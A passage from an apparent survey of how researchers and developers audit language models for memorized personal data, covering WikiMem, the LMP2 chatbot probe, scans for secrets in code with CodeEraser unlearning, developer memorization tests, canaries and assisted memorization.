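Web presence clearly affected memorization in every model, but low web presence gave limited protection. LLaMA 3.1-8B had memorized at least one property for 97 of the 100 lesser-known people.

The effect of size is less regular. Pythia-6.9B scored far higher than Pythia-410M and slightly higher than Pythia-12B. The two LLaMA models were almost equal on well-known people, and the smaller one scored higher on lesser-known people. Strength increased with size in the Pythia, Qwen and LLaMA families. Staufer suggests that larger models hold facts with greater certainty but do not necessarily memorize more of them.

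Mistral-Small-24B doesn't fit this pattern, as it scored below the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on every measure. Staufer questioned its chat version by hand about five of the lesser-known people, with hints from their Wikipedia pages, and got only general answers. Its developer may have filtered the training data or removed duplicates. An auditor therefore can't infer from a model's size what it holds about someone.

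The average also combines very different results for different properties. Staufer and Morehouse repeated the test on the well-known people with the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA 3.1-8B, which was further trained to follow requests. It ranked the right answer first in 78% of sentences about occupation and 77% about birthplace, but only 39% about language, 37% about citizenship and 6% about sex or gender.

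The original test probably produced a low result for sex or gender because it failed to detect what the model could state or guess. Staufer had suspected safety training, but a version of the method adapted for commercial chatbots scored 54% on the same property and model. The test is also poorly suited to this property because a random sample of 100 people contains hardly any values besides male and female.

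### Why extra context lowered the scores

Many people share a name, so Staufer also tried adding up to four other facts to identify the right person. For example, the test sentence about the rapper 50 Cent's number of children first gave his citizenship, birthplace and occupation. The added facts lowered both rates and strengths in all models. In contrast, Kim and colleagues had found that adding a person's phone number to the prompt made the model produce the correct email address about five times as often.

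Staufer's explanation is that context makes several answers plausible and so reduces the advantage of the true one. The two tests also use different context. Kim and colleagues took their contact details from the Pile, where the items were linked to the same name, so a prompt with a phone number may resemble the original training text. WikiMem's added sentences come from a database and may not resemble any of the training text. The correction for similar names could also contribute. If the scrambled names receive the same context, the score subtracts whatever the model can infer from it.

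Without context, WikiMem cannot be used to determine which of several people with the same name a model's association is about. This matters far more for a private person with a common name than for 50 Cent.

### How many wordings have to succeed?

Staufer defines the strict criterion in one passage as the percentage of wordings in which a true value ranks first, but says in another that a fact counts only if all eleven wordings succeed. The published figures fit the first definition. Pythia-410M had memorized at least one property for 94 of the 100 well-known people. Under the all-eleven rule, that would mean at least 94 of about 500 facts, or 19%, but the reported rate is 10.2%. Staufer and Morehouse also count individual sentences in their repeat of the test, where 2,599 of 5,478 succeeded, or 47.4%. Elsewhere they describe WikiMem's rule as a majority of wordings, but they don't use that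 rule for their figures either.

The 38.8% for LLaMA 3.1-8B is an average over facts and wordings, not the share of facts the model had memorized. A model could reach it by getting some facts right in every wording and the rest in none, or by getting every fact right in about four wordings out of eleven. If one successful wording is enough, more than 80% of the facts about well-known people count as memorized, which suggests that many associations appear only in some wordings.

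Suppose "beekeeper" ranks first in six of the eleven sentences about Mirela Dosk. The fact counts as memorized if one success or a majority is enough, but not if all eleven sentences must succeed. The published kind of rate counts individual sentences, so hers would add six successes out of eleven.

Staufer argues that the lenient threshold may be enough under the GDPR's test of reasonably likely means. If one wording works, a person is not much safer because ten others fail. But as the beekeeper example shows, ranking a fact first is not the same as retrieving it, so a regulator would still want to see the model produce the fact.

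A lenient threshold also lets in more lucky guesses. A model with no information about a fact would rank the true value first in about one test out of 101. If the eleven wordings were independent, at least one would succeed by chance for about 10% of facts. An auditor could use the lenient rule to find candidates, then confirm them with new wordings before adding them to a forget set. After removal, the lenient rule is the safer choice because the removal has failed if even one wording reliably retrieves the fact.

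### Turning the results into a forget set

For each person, WikiMem produces a list of triples with a success rate and a strength. Staufer proposes building forget sets from these lists but does not remove any content, so how well the sets would work is still unknown.

Suppose the list for Mirela Dosk contains her occupation and her blood type, and she wants only the blood type removed. The developer could insert her true blood type into some of the eleven templates and use those sentences as the forget set. The developer should save the other templates for the re-audit, since a model may stop completing the sentences used for unlearning but still complete a paraphrase. The retain set would include her occupation and facts about other people with the same blood type.

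The counterfactual values could serve as the invented answers that direct preference optimization requires. But a model that learns to prefer the wrong blood type would state something false about the person.

Researchers who remove information about real people from models often use much longer texts. *RWKU* (2024), a benchmark by Jin and colleagues, targets famous people and includes questions about closely related knowledge to check whether unlearning damages it. *RepSelect* (2026) used 801 RWKU passages about ten people, or about 80 per person, as a forget set and 658 passages about ten others as a retain set. Few private people have that much text about them, and a handful of short probe sentences might not be an adequate substitute.

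Common values are also hard to remove because training on the retain set can keep reinforcing them. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) found that, in models that process both images and text, attributes shared by many people survived unlearning more often than unique identifiers. A re-audit therefore has to test the link between the person and the value, and WikiMem's corrections for general popularity and similar names should help with this.

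The same experiments found that a model may no longer state a person's attribute but still identify the person from it. WikiMem's published test covers only the direction from name to value. Its dataset contains 100 sampled names for each property, so an auditor could keep the value fixed and rank the true name against those names. This would be useful for a phone number or an unusual conviction, but not for a blood type.

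### Who and what the test leaves out

Everyone in the experiment has a Wikidata entry, including the people Staufer calls lesser-known. The results therefore don't show how much information models hold about people who appear only in a local newspaper or a forum. The five tested properties are also less sensitive than many of the 243 in the dataset. All the sentences are in English, and a model might respond differently in the language most texts about a person were written in.

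The counterfactual values vary in difficulty, and an easy set can make vague knowledge look precise. Suppose a model has learned only that a man is French. If his birthplace is a village near Lyon and none of the 100 alternatives is in France, the village may rank first even though the model has never associated him with it. Other villages near Lyon would make a better test. The test also misses real knowledge, for example when a model ranks "mathematician" above "logician" for someone Wikidata lists as a logician. Some values may rank higher or lower merely because of how well they fit the sentence grammatically.

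The auditor also has to know the true value in advance. People can usually supply their own, but a woman who wants to check whether a model has memorized her diagnosis must reveal it to whoever runs the test. Without a true value the ranking is hard to interpret, because some candidate always comes first. *Confess What You Know* (2026) avoids this requirement by questioning the model about a person and building the forget set from its answers.

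A related problem is that WikiMem's standard procedure can miss claims a model invents about a person. Magnussen and Böhme (2026), in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, argue that privacy researchers have neglected false statements about real people. WikiMem includes criminal convictions, but a man with none has no true value to test, so the standard procedure would not report it if a model associated him with murder. An auditor who already knew about the accusation could enter "murder" as the value to test and score it the same way.

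Finally, the auditor needs the probabilities that the model assigns to full sentences the auditor chooses. Anyone can calculate these for an open model. Staufer points to techniques for reconstructing them from closed models, but commercial chat services usually provide probabilities only for text that the model generates, if they provide any. Staufer and Morehouse therefore had to use short completion tasks instead of full sentences to test models such as GPT-4o.

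## LMP2: auditing commercial chatbots from the outside

Commercial chat services rarely give probabilities for sentences that an outsider supplies, so Staufer and Morehouse turned WikiMem's test into a word-completion task and built a browser tool for it called the Language Model Privacy Probe (LMP2). Asking the chatbot to repeat a sentence about a person would not have helped, because any probabilities it returned would mostly reflect the instruction to repeat.

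Users type in their full name, pick from 50 of WikiMem's 243 properties and enter the true value for each one they pick. The browser keeps the full value and sends only its first two characters. This gives users little protection from the model's provider, which still receives their name and those two characters.

### One property for one person

Suppose Mirela Dosk, the invented beekeeper from the previous section, has blue eyes and wants to know what eye colour GPT-4o associates with her. The browser shortens "blue" to "bl". LMP2 adds 20 random two-letter fragments, such as "ta" and "en", and puts each fragment into up to five wordings, for example "Mirela Dosk's eye color is bl". It tells the model that the last word is incomplete and asks for only the corrected word. The model can continue a fragment or replace it, so "ta" might come back as "tan" or "brown". With five wordings and one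 true value, the tool sends 5 × (1 + 20) = 105 requests.

From the probability of each answer, LMP2 subtracts the probability it got when "Person" stood in place of the name. It then ranks every answer v by a score:

score(v) = 0.95 × c(v) / c_max + 0.05 × p(v)

Here c(v) is the number of requests that produced the answer, c_max is the count for the most frequent answer, and p(v) is the average probability after the subtraction. The results below are invented.

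| Answer | Times from "bl" | Times from false fragments | Average probability after subtraction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 5 | 27 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Brown | 0 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Green | 0 | 23 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Hazel | 0 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

LMP2 keeps up to 20 answers and selects those that score above a cutoff. The cutoff is stricter when the user has entered only one true value. Here only "blue" passes. A selected answer's association strength is its score divided by the total score of all selected answers.

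Confidence measures how far the evidence points to a single answer. LMP2 multiplies each answer's count by its average probability, which gives 12.8 for "blue" and 28.4 for all four answers together, so "blue" has a share of 45%. It also calculates how lopsided the distribution is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports the larger of the two figures. Here the second figure is 13%, so the confidence is 45%. If the confidence is below 15%, users see a message that there are no meaningful associations.

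Some services return no probabilities. For these, LMP2 counts each answer as a vote, which makes its strength and confidence figures less reliable.

### Famous people and invented names

Staufer and Morehouse tried the method on eight models, all from 2025 or earlier. Three were small open models (Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B) and five were commercial ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3 and Cohere's Command A). For each property they took 100 famous people from Wikidata. For comparison, they made up 100 names by combining first names and surnames of different origins, and used Google searches to discard any that resembled a real person's.

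The models were generally more confident about the famous people than about the invented ones. Staufer and Morehouse take this to confirm that LMP2 detects real associations. But an invented person has no true eye colour or birthplace to use as a fragment in the test, so some of the gap may come from the fragments rather than the names.

High confidence is also weak evidence of accuracy. GPT-4o's average confidence about famous people's net worth was 0.85, but only 1% of its selected answers were correct. Several models kept answering "ambidextrous" when asked which hand a person uses. However, the automatic marking rejected some good answers, such as "doctorate" for a woman whose listed degree was Doctor of Philosophy.

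The best evidence of memorization is that 83% of GPT-4o's selected answers for famous people's dates of birth counted as correct. Staufer and Morehouse point out that a random guess at a full date would succeed less than once in 35,000 tries. That figure doesn't apply directly to this test, because the completion task often cut dates short and the marking accepted answers that were only similar to the true value, so some of the successes may not be full dates. Still, it wouldn't be surprising if GPT-4o knew when celebrities were born.

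Staufer and Morehouse also ran LMP2 on the 5,478 sentences they had used to repeat the WikiMem test on Llama 3.1 8B. LMP2 found memorization in 2,931 of them and WikiMem in 2,599, but only 1,598 were found by both. Two unrelated tests with the same success rates would both find memorization in about 1,390, so the methods are far from interchangeable. LMP2 was also more sensitive to wording. The model correctly completed "Jussi Jääskeläinen's birthplace is mi" as "Mikkeli", but ranked that answer much lower when "birth location" replaced "birthplace".

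### What 303 people found out about themselves

Before releasing the tool to users, Staufer and Morehouse surveyed 155 EU residents. Of these, 60% wanted to try it and another 20% thought they might. Respondents were most concerned about a model producing their phone number, residence or medical condition.

Another 303 people from 19 EU countries then used LMP2 with GPT-4o. Each chose three properties and judged whether the answers were right. GPT-4o's first answer was correct 45% of the time. This average depends heavily on what people chose to test. More than a third tested sex or gender, the property with the highest accuracy, and only four tested their phone number.

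GPT-4o reached at least 60% accuracy on 11 of the 50 properties: sex or gender, sexual orientation, native language, languages spoken, citizenship, eye colour, hair colour, facial hair, place of education, awards received and number of people killed. The figure for awards comes from only three participants. Eight participants asked how many people they had killed, and GPT-4o was right about seven, presumably because it answered zero.

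Participants considered 4% of the outputs privacy violations and 87% not violations, and were unsure about the rest. Even among correct outputs, they considered only 5% violations. Yet 72% of participants said they would want popular models to erase or correct personal data generated about them.

These two results are compatible because the first concerns three answers, mostly about harmless traits that participants had chosen themselves, while the second concerns anything a model might generate about them. Participants could not tell whether an answer came from a web page about them or from a guess. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) suggests that people may judge information a system has received about them differently from what it has inferred.

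### Does GPT-4o know these people?

Staufer and Morehouse report that GPT-4o can "confidently generate" 11 attributes of everyday people. This phrase describes the model's outputs and does not mean the model learned anything about these people. The table compares its accuracy for participants and for famous people. The comparison is rough because participants marked the first answer themselves, while the figures for famous people are the share of selected answers that passed automatic marking.

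| Property | Participants | Famous people |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94% (101 of 107) | 99% |
| Sexual orientation | 84% (51 of 61) | 88% |
| Native language | 77% (43 of 56) | 92% |
| Eye colour | 72% (39 of 54) | 92% |
| Occupation | 7% (2 of 30) | 61% |
| Date of birth | 4% (2 of 45) | 83% |

GPT-4o did well on traits that have few possible values or can be inferred from a name. In 25 of the 30 tests of occupation, participants said the information was online, but GPT-4o got only two right. It should have done better if it had memorized web pages about the participants.

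A simple check is to ask how well someone would do by always giving the commonest answer. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), which tested whether models can infer personal traits from the advertisements people see, includes such a baseline. Staufer and Morehouse don't report one, so it has to be estimated here:

- **Sex or gender.** About 62% of the participants were men, so answering "male" every time would have been right in roughly 62% of cases. GPT-4o did much better, but most first names reveal a person's sex.
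- **Sexual orientation.** The constant answer "heterosexual" would equal GPT-4o's result in any group that is 84% heterosexual. Surveys of the general population usually find a share at least that high, so GPT-4o may have done no better than this.
- **Eye colour.** "Brown" would probably be right less than 72% of the time, since the participants included many Poles and Germans as well as Portuguese and Italians. But a guesser who could also see the names would do better, because blue eyes are more common in Poland than in Portugal.

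Names can reveal a lot about a person's origin. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) cites a language model system that recognised names from many cultures with 93.1% accuracy. In the LMP2 study, GPT-4o was right 50.3% of the time for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% for those who thought it did not. WikiMem corrects for such clues by testing similar names, but LMP2 dropped that correction and kept only the comparison with "Person".

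Even that comparison hardly affects the ranking, because the subtraction changes only p(v), which has a weight of 5% in the score. The other 95% depends on the number of times an answer appears, so an answer that GPT-4o would give for anybody can still come first.

### How much does the fragment give away?

LMP2 also gives the model the first two letters of the right answer. For eye colour, "bl" practically means blue and "br" means brown. All the false fragments contain at least one vowel, so "bl", "br" and "gr" can only come from the true value. In the example above, "brown" would have beaten "blue" 30 to 27 without the five requests that contained "bl".

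How often this happened in the study depends on how GPT-4o handled the false fragments. If it mostly ignored them and named an eye colour anyway, five requests out of 105 would rarely decide the result. The true fragment could easily decide the result if GPT-4o instead turned the false ones into unrelated words.

The results for sexual orientation suggest that the fragment did matter. Staufer and Morehouse list "bisexual" among the answers that models tend to default to. If GPT-4o also defaults to "bisexual", that answer would have been wrong for most participants, and a name is almost no help in guessing orientation. Fragments such as "he" for "heterosexual" would then be the most likely source of its 84%.

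A fragment doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though. GPT-4o gave the right number of children in only 48% of cases, even though cutting a one-digit number to two characters leaves it whole. It never got a participant's height right in 47 tests, although the first two digits narrow the possibilities considerably.

Staufer and Morehouse varied the number of false fragments, using Llama 3.1 8B and famous people. The success rate was 52.98% with the true fragment alone and 53.50% when 20 false ones were added, so the false fragments made little difference. The test didn't measure what the true fragment contributes, because every run included it. To find out, an auditor could withhold the true fragment, or keep it and replace the person's name with a similar one. If "blue" still came first for a different Polish-sounding name, the answer would not be specific to the participant.

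### The defence

Staufer and Morehouse argue that if GPT-4o had simply guessed the majority value, it should have done badly for people with less common traits, but its accuracy stayed fairly high for blue eyes, for example. They call this analysis exploratory and accept that clues in names may have contributed. The result is evidence against the model always answering "brown", but it doesn't rule out that the fragment helped, since the fragment would help as much with a rare trait as with a common one.

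GPT-4o was right about 60.8% of the features that participants had seen or put online, compared with 32.2% of the others. Memorization of web pages could explain this gap, but so could the different kinds of features in the two groups. Participants said that their sex was online in 87% of cases and their weight in 10%, and sex is far easier to guess. A fairer comparison would look at one property at a time, for example whether GPT-4o is right more often about the birthplaces of people who have published them than of people who haven't.

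Staufer and Morehouse's main defence is that the person concerned and a regulator should care whether the model reliably attaches a claim to a name, even if it never memorized that claim. They recommend treating consistent outputs about a person as personal data even when they are false. This is convincing about harm, since a chatbot that regularly calls someone a convicted criminal can ruin their reputation without having memorized anything. It is less convincing as an interpretation of the LMP2 results, because ordinary users don't supply the first letters of the answer, as LMP2 does. They also say that the method cannot predict how often a detail would come up in daily use.

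### From a result to a removal request

Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, describe nine obstacles they met in this work. The most important one for unlearning is that a memorized fact, an inference and a lucky guess can produce the same output. An LMP2 result is therefore not ready to go into a forget set.

Shared names, already a problem for WikiMem, also complicate removal. Suppose GPT-4o associates "Jane Doe" with nursing because of a page about a nurse with that name. If an accountant also named Jane Doe asks for the association to be removed, removing it could delete correct information about the nurse. The auditor can add context, such as "Jane Doe from Stuttgart", but Staufer and colleagues warn that this may steer the model towards stereotypes about people from Stuttgart. A developer would need enough context in the forget set to identify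 the right person, and facts about other people with the same name in the retain set.

People also move house and change jobs. An audit that tests only a woman's current address may miss an old one that the model has memorized, and a forget set built from that audit would leave the old address in the model. To have such details removed, she would also have to list her former addresses and jobs, including those she would rather not send to a chatbot company.

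Phone numbers and medical conditions were among participants' greatest worries, but because of this reluctance, fewer than 3% chose to test either. GPT-4o got none of the four phone numbers or nine medical conditions right. With so few tests, this is weak reassurance. Even if GPT-4o could produce half of all phone numbers, there would be a 6% chance of it failing all four tests. Researchers could get better evidence from volunteers who agree in advance to test a fixed set of sensitive details.

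### When there is no record to remove

If GPT-4o infers from someone's surname that she speaks Polish, it would probably still do so after the provider deleted every page about her and retrained it. The provider could make the model forget what Polish surnames look like, but this would damage ordinary knowledge, as in the example of hook turns and Melbourne.

It could also put the sentence "Mirela Dosk's native language is Polish" into a forget set. The unlearning method might stop the model from completing that sentence, but the general knowledge behind the answer would remain, and another wording could still produce the answer. Luo and colleagues raise a similar concern that some editing methods in existing privacy research target leaked details without checking whether the model had memorized them.

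For inferred details, it makes more sense for a provider to change what the model does with its knowledge. The provider could train the model not to state the sexual orientation, religion or health of private individuals unless the user has supplied that information, or it could filter out such answers. A general rule like this would protect people who have never heard of LMP2, and the provider would not need a list of names. However, this would be output suppression rather than unlearning, because the model would keep the associations.

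Ministral 8B's confidence was close to zero for invented names and moderate to high for famous people, which shows that a model can have low confidence when it lacks information about a person. Staufer and Morehouse suspect a deliberate safeguard, though they have no direct evidence. Ministral 8B was also the least accurate of the eight models on famous people, so its caution may have reduced its accuracy.

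Guesses that change with the prompt's wording give a provider even less to remove. Staufer and Morehouse would exclude them from the right to erasure and grant only a limited form of that right for consistent inferences. But LMP2's confidence score is poorly suited to separating the two, because models can repeat a default answer such as "ambidextrous" with high confidence for people they have no information about.

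The outputs alone are not enough to distinguish the cases. A data protection lawyer whom Staufer and Morehouse consulted recommended that LMP2 record the model version, the time and the exact prompts, and show how stable each answer is. With that record, a provider could repeat the test without the true fragment and with similar names, then search its training data for the person. If it finds a page that states the detail, it can add that page to a forget set.

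## Scanning a model against its own training data

A developer that has kept its training data can search it for anything that looks like a personal detail or a password, without waiting for someone to ask about a name. It can then give the model the exact text that came before each item and check whether the model completes it correctly. The data provides both the true answer and the training wording, and the developer often knows which file each item came from. People who use WikiMem or LMP2 must already know the true answer and can only guess at the wording.

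### Searching code for secrets

Programmers sometimes leave passwords and email addresses in code they publish, and models trained on that code can memorize them. In *Scrub It Out!*, Chu, Wan and colleagues (2026) searched a 50-gigabyte collection of about five million Python files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. CodeParrot, one of the model families they tested, was trained on this collection. For the CodeGen and Qwen2.5-Coder models they tested, it is only a substitute for the actual training data.

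The first scan used detect-secrets, a tool that looks for patterns typical of email addresses, IP addresses and keys (strings that work like passwords for online services). After local IP addresses and email addresses containing the word "example" were discarded, 939,665 of 5.3 million samples (about 18%) still contained something sensitive.

Chu and colleagues argue that treating every word to which the model assigns a low probability as private fails for code, because programmers invent unusual but harmless variable names and real keys often follow predictable patterns.

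Chu and colleagues then measured how well a model had memorized each secret. The model receives up to 128 tokens of the harmless text before the secret and predicts the secret one token at a time. After each prediction it receives the correct token, even if its prediction was wrong. Memorization accuracy is the share of the secret's tokens it predicts correctly. To save computing time, they scored only samples of up to 512 tokens, about half of those flagged, on two small models. This took less than six hours on a single graphics processor (GPU).

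They set each model's cut-off at its average accuracy on code it could not have seen. For CodeParrot and CodeGen, they collected 10,000 files that were newer than the models and in programming languages missing from their training data, such as Ruby and Rust. The cut-off was 45.57% for CodeParrot-small (110 million parameters) and 48.79% for CodeGen (350 million). CodeParrot-small exceeded its cut-off on 376,740 samples and CodeGen on 363,806, about 7% of the dataset in each case.

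### Does the 7% measure memorization?

An average is a low cut-off, because many unseen files will also score above it. The comparison is also uneven, because the cut-off comes from ordinary code in unfamiliar languages, in stretches of up to 128 tokens, while the scores come from short strings with easily predicted parts such as "@gmail.com".

A model can score above the cut-off on a sentence even when it gets the names in it wrong. In a worked example from Chu and colleagues, the sentence is "This file is part of EasyBuild created by the HPC team." The model correctly predicts six of the eleven tokens after the first, an accuracy of 54.55%, which is above the cut-offs of all five models in the study. But it predicts "PyGithub" instead of "EasyBuild" and "VSC" instead of "HPC".

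Extraction likelihood is a stricter measure. The model continues freely from each point in the text, and the score is the share of short token sequences in its output that also occur in the real continuation. With sequences of three tokens, the same sentence scores 10.91%, which is below every model's cut-off. Chu and colleagues left this measure out of the large scan because it takes longer to compute.

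They also illustrate memorization with a copyright line that names "Daniel" and continues with an email address beginning "daniel". Luo and colleagues found that models can often construct such an address from the name. The 7% therefore probably includes many secrets that the models partly guessed, though the scan left half of the flagged samples unscored.

For the removal experiments, Chu and colleagues used a much stricter list of 10,000 samples per model, with an accuracy of around 90% or more. Accuracy that high is good evidence that a model memorized a long random key, which nobody could guess, but it is weaker evidence for an email address that follows a naming convention.

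### Removing the secret and keeping the code

Chu and colleagues drew 32 samples at random from a model's list as the forget set and used 32 harmless memorized samples as the retain set. They repeated this five times and averaged the results for three variants of gradient ascent.

Plain gradient ascent makes the whole sample less probable, including the ordinary code around the secret. Constraint-based unlearning adds a term based on KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. This term keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's on the retain set and pushes them away on the forget set.

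CodeEraser, which Chu and colleagues developed, uses the position of each secret within the file. It makes only the secret less probable and continues ordinary training on the surrounding code:

loss = −NLL(secret) + 0.5 × NLL(surrounding code) + 0.1 × KL term

The method adjusts the parameters to lower this loss, which raises the secret's negative log-likelihood (NLL) and lowers the surrounding code's. In the line "password: ABC", it would target only "ABC". The KL term works as before, but applies to the secret instead of the whole sample.

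The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The last two columns come from HumanEval, a set of programming problems. "Ability kept" averages the results for one, five and ten attempts per problem.

| Version of the model | Memorization accuracy | Extraction likelihood (10-token sequences) | Problems solved at first attempt | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.26% | 75.15% | 61.07% | 100% |
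| After gradient ascent | 24.15% | 8.24% | 40.67% | 71.44% |
| After constraint-based unlearning | 16.63% | 5.48% | 48.54% | 85.83% |
| After CodeEraser | 8.49% | 3.68% | 61.65% | 99.99% |
| Cut-off for forgetting | 40.99% | 8.82% | | |

All three methods brought all five models below their cut-offs, so they differed mainly in how much they damaged the models' abilities. CodeEraser's advantage was even larger on the 1.5-billion-parameter CodeParrot, which kept 89% of its ability, compared with 55% after gradient ascent and 50% after constraint-based unlearning. On the two CodeGen models, CodeEraser removed less memorization than the other methods but again did less damage.

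The cut-offs apply to the average of all 32 samples. An average extraction likelihood as low as 3.68% is possible even if the model can still reproduce one of the 32 secrets in full, so a developer should check each secret separately. CodeEraser also pushed memorization accuracy far below the 41% that the model reached on unseen code. A model that had never seen the secrets would probably assign them a higher probability.

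Removing 32 samples from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B took about 25 minutes on four GPUs. CodeParrot kept its coding ability when Chu and colleagues removed up to 128 samples, but that ability declined noticeably when they removed 256 or 512. They leave removals on the scale of 10,000 samples to future work, though the scan of CodeParrot-small had flagged almost 40 times that many.

A developer would have to choose which findings to include in the forget set. Email and home addresses may be a higher priority than keys and passwords, even though keys and passwords seem more urgent, because addresses are harder to change. Once the owner replaces a key or password, the memorized copy is useless.

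### What developers test before a release

Most developers who publish memorization results test a random sample of training text instead of searching for particular secrets. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical procedure for a family of open models. The testers sample passages from across the training data, give the model 50 tokens from each, and compare its next 50 with the original. They count a passage as exactly memorized if all 50 match and as approximately memorized if up to 10% differ. Approximate memorization was about 24 times as common as exact memorization.

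For Gemma 3, Google then ran its Sensitive Data Protection service on the outputs that matched the training data. This detector uses broad rules and ignores context, so it produces many false alarms. Even so, it found no personal information in the memorized outputs of any Gemma 3 model. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same result for Google's closed models.

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) applied the Gemma 3 test to about a million samples. They found no memorization in VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy. All the earlier Gemma models had memorized a detectable amount, although the rate fell with newer versions. The noise added during training for privacy makes VaultGemma less capable than models trained without it.

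The newest report in the family, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), gives less information. It states that the developers filtered certain personal information out of the training data and tried to reduce the risk of recitation, but it includes no memorization rate. Without a test of the finished model, nobody outside the company can tell how much got through the filters.

*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) tested for memorization in AMALIA, a model made by further training EuroLLM on Portuguese web pages. The test gave AMALIA the first half of a document and counted how many words it reproduced before diverging from the second half. In over 99% of cases, it reproduced six words or fewer. EuroLLM did about as well on the same documents, so the extra training seems to have added little memorization.

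### What a random sample can miss

If a developer tests a million passages and the model reproduces none of them, the true rate of reproduction could still be as high as three in a million, the usual 95% upper limit for such a result. A corpus of a trillion tokens contains 10 billion passages of 100 tokens, so the model could have memorized as many as 30,000 of them.

The 50-token rule can also miss short details. If a model reproduces someone's phone number correctly and then continues with different words, the passage doesn't count as memorized and isn't checked for personal data. Subramani and colleagues avoided this by testing each detail on its own. Pythia-6.9B reproduced about 20% of email addresses and 3% of US phone numbers in the usual format. These figures are compatible with Google's because the models are different, but the same kind of test on Gemma could have found leaks that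 the routine test would miss.

Detectors also make mistakes. Subramani and colleagues estimate that only about 22% of the US or Canadian phone numbers and 77% of the email addresses their rules flagged in the Pile were genuine. They checked a sample of the flagged strings but did not measure how many the rules missed. A pattern for phone numbers also cannot find a sentence about someone's divorce or illness.

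Trying each passage several times also reveals more memorized text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested Comma, a model with a public training corpus. A single attempt reproduced the next 50 tokens 2.15% of the time. With ten attempts per passage, the model succeeded at least once for 3.1% of passages.

Finally, a passage may become extractable only when other text comes before it. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) tested 50,000 passages from the Pile's web pages on three open models, with each passage presented alone, after a related document and after an unrelated one. Putting a document first imitates chatbots that look up documents before answering.

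A 32-token continuation counted as extractable if its NLL was below 16, meaning the model had a chance of more than about one in nine million of writing it in a single attempt. Adding a document to the context pushed more passages out of the extractable group than into it. But some became extractable only with the added text, so a test without context would miss them. Almost all the changes involved passages close to the cut-off, while strongly memorized passages stayed extractable in every condition.

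Other errors make a scan overstate how much sensitive content a model has memorized. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) examined what models reproduced from patients' notes when the prompt contained details of a visit. It found that 36% of the memorized tokens came from templates, such as standard phrases for normal findings. These tokens contain no information about a particular patient and don't belong in a forget set.

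### Planted canaries

A scan may find nothing because the model has memorized little or because the scan is too weak. To test the scan, a developer can plant artificial strings, called canaries, in the training data and create similar strings that are left out. If the scan cannot distinguish the planted strings from the omitted ones after training, its negative results on real data are weak evidence that the model has not memorized that data.

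Developers usually make canaries from random tokens. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that models don't memorize these particularly well, so tests that rely on them underestimate leakage. They made their own canaries by adding a single secret token to each of a set of ordinary passages. In some canaries they chose the token at random, and in others they used a rare token, a token that seldom follows the one before it, or a new token that occurred nowhere else in training.

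They then fine-tuned ten models on conversations in which people describe themselves and used membership inference to identify the planted canaries. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, at a 1% false positive rate, the test detected 4.2% of the canaries with random tokens and 49.6% of those with new tokens. If a developer planted 500 canaries and withheld another 500, the test would find 21 of the planted canaries if they had random tokens and 248 if they had new ones. In both cases, it would wrongly flag five of the withheld canaries.

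These results come from fine-tuning in which the model learned only the secret token, not the passage before it. When Panda and colleagues trained on the entire text, as developers do in the main training phase, detection on the same model fell to 13.2% for new tokens. For random tokens it was 0.8%, no better than guessing. A developer relying on random canaries would have found no sign of memorization here, even though the model had retained traces of other canaries.

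Canaries with new tokens don't always work best. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B made 52.4% of the canaries with unlikely token pairs detectable, compared with 44.2% of the random canaries and only 28.2% of those with new tokens. A developer should therefore plant several kinds of canary.

Membership inference works much better on canaries than on ordinary text because canaries are designed to stand out. Detecting a canary this way shows that the model has retained a trace of the string, but not that a user could extract it. To check the whole pipeline, a developer could also plant invented email addresses and phone numbers, then see whether the detector finds them in the data and whether the extraction test recovers them from the model. All canaries must be planted before training, so they can't help someone auditing an existing model.

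*Apertus* (2025) tests an open model with natural text, planting passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, in the training data and repeating some of them up to 128 times. The finished models' continuations were no closer to the originals than unrelated Gutenberg texts were. The paper attributes this to a training method that leaves some tokens out of the learning objective, which makes it hard for the model to learn a long passage word for word. The test used 500-token continuations, so it doesn't show whether short personal details are equally safe.

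### How later training changes what leaks

Even a sensitive scan describes only one version of a model. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a developer changes the training data. They inserted email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails, into Wikipedia text, using each address only once. They then fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and saved a copy after every tenth of the training.

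Borkar and colleagues gave each saved copy of the model 25,000 short prompts of random web text and searched its output for addresses from the training data. The original model had produced none of these addresses from the same prompts. Some addresses could be extracted from the first copy saved after the model had trained on them, but others became extractable only later, after it had trained on different text. They call this delayed effect assisted memorization, and it made up to a third of all the memorization they saw.

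The later text often contained similar names. To test whether this was the cause, they took 177 addresses that had become extractable in this way, removed the text with overlapping names and repeated that part of the training. Only ten of the addresses were still extractable. In a separate test with four addresses, they replaced the later text with other data from the same collection. The addresses became extractable in about 36% of these runs, so extractability depended heavily on which text came next.

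Some of these addresses may not have been memorized in the strict sense. A model that has just processed many texts about people called John may combine that name with a common surname and domain, and happen to produce an address from the training data. The experiment doesn't fully distinguish such coincidences from recall.

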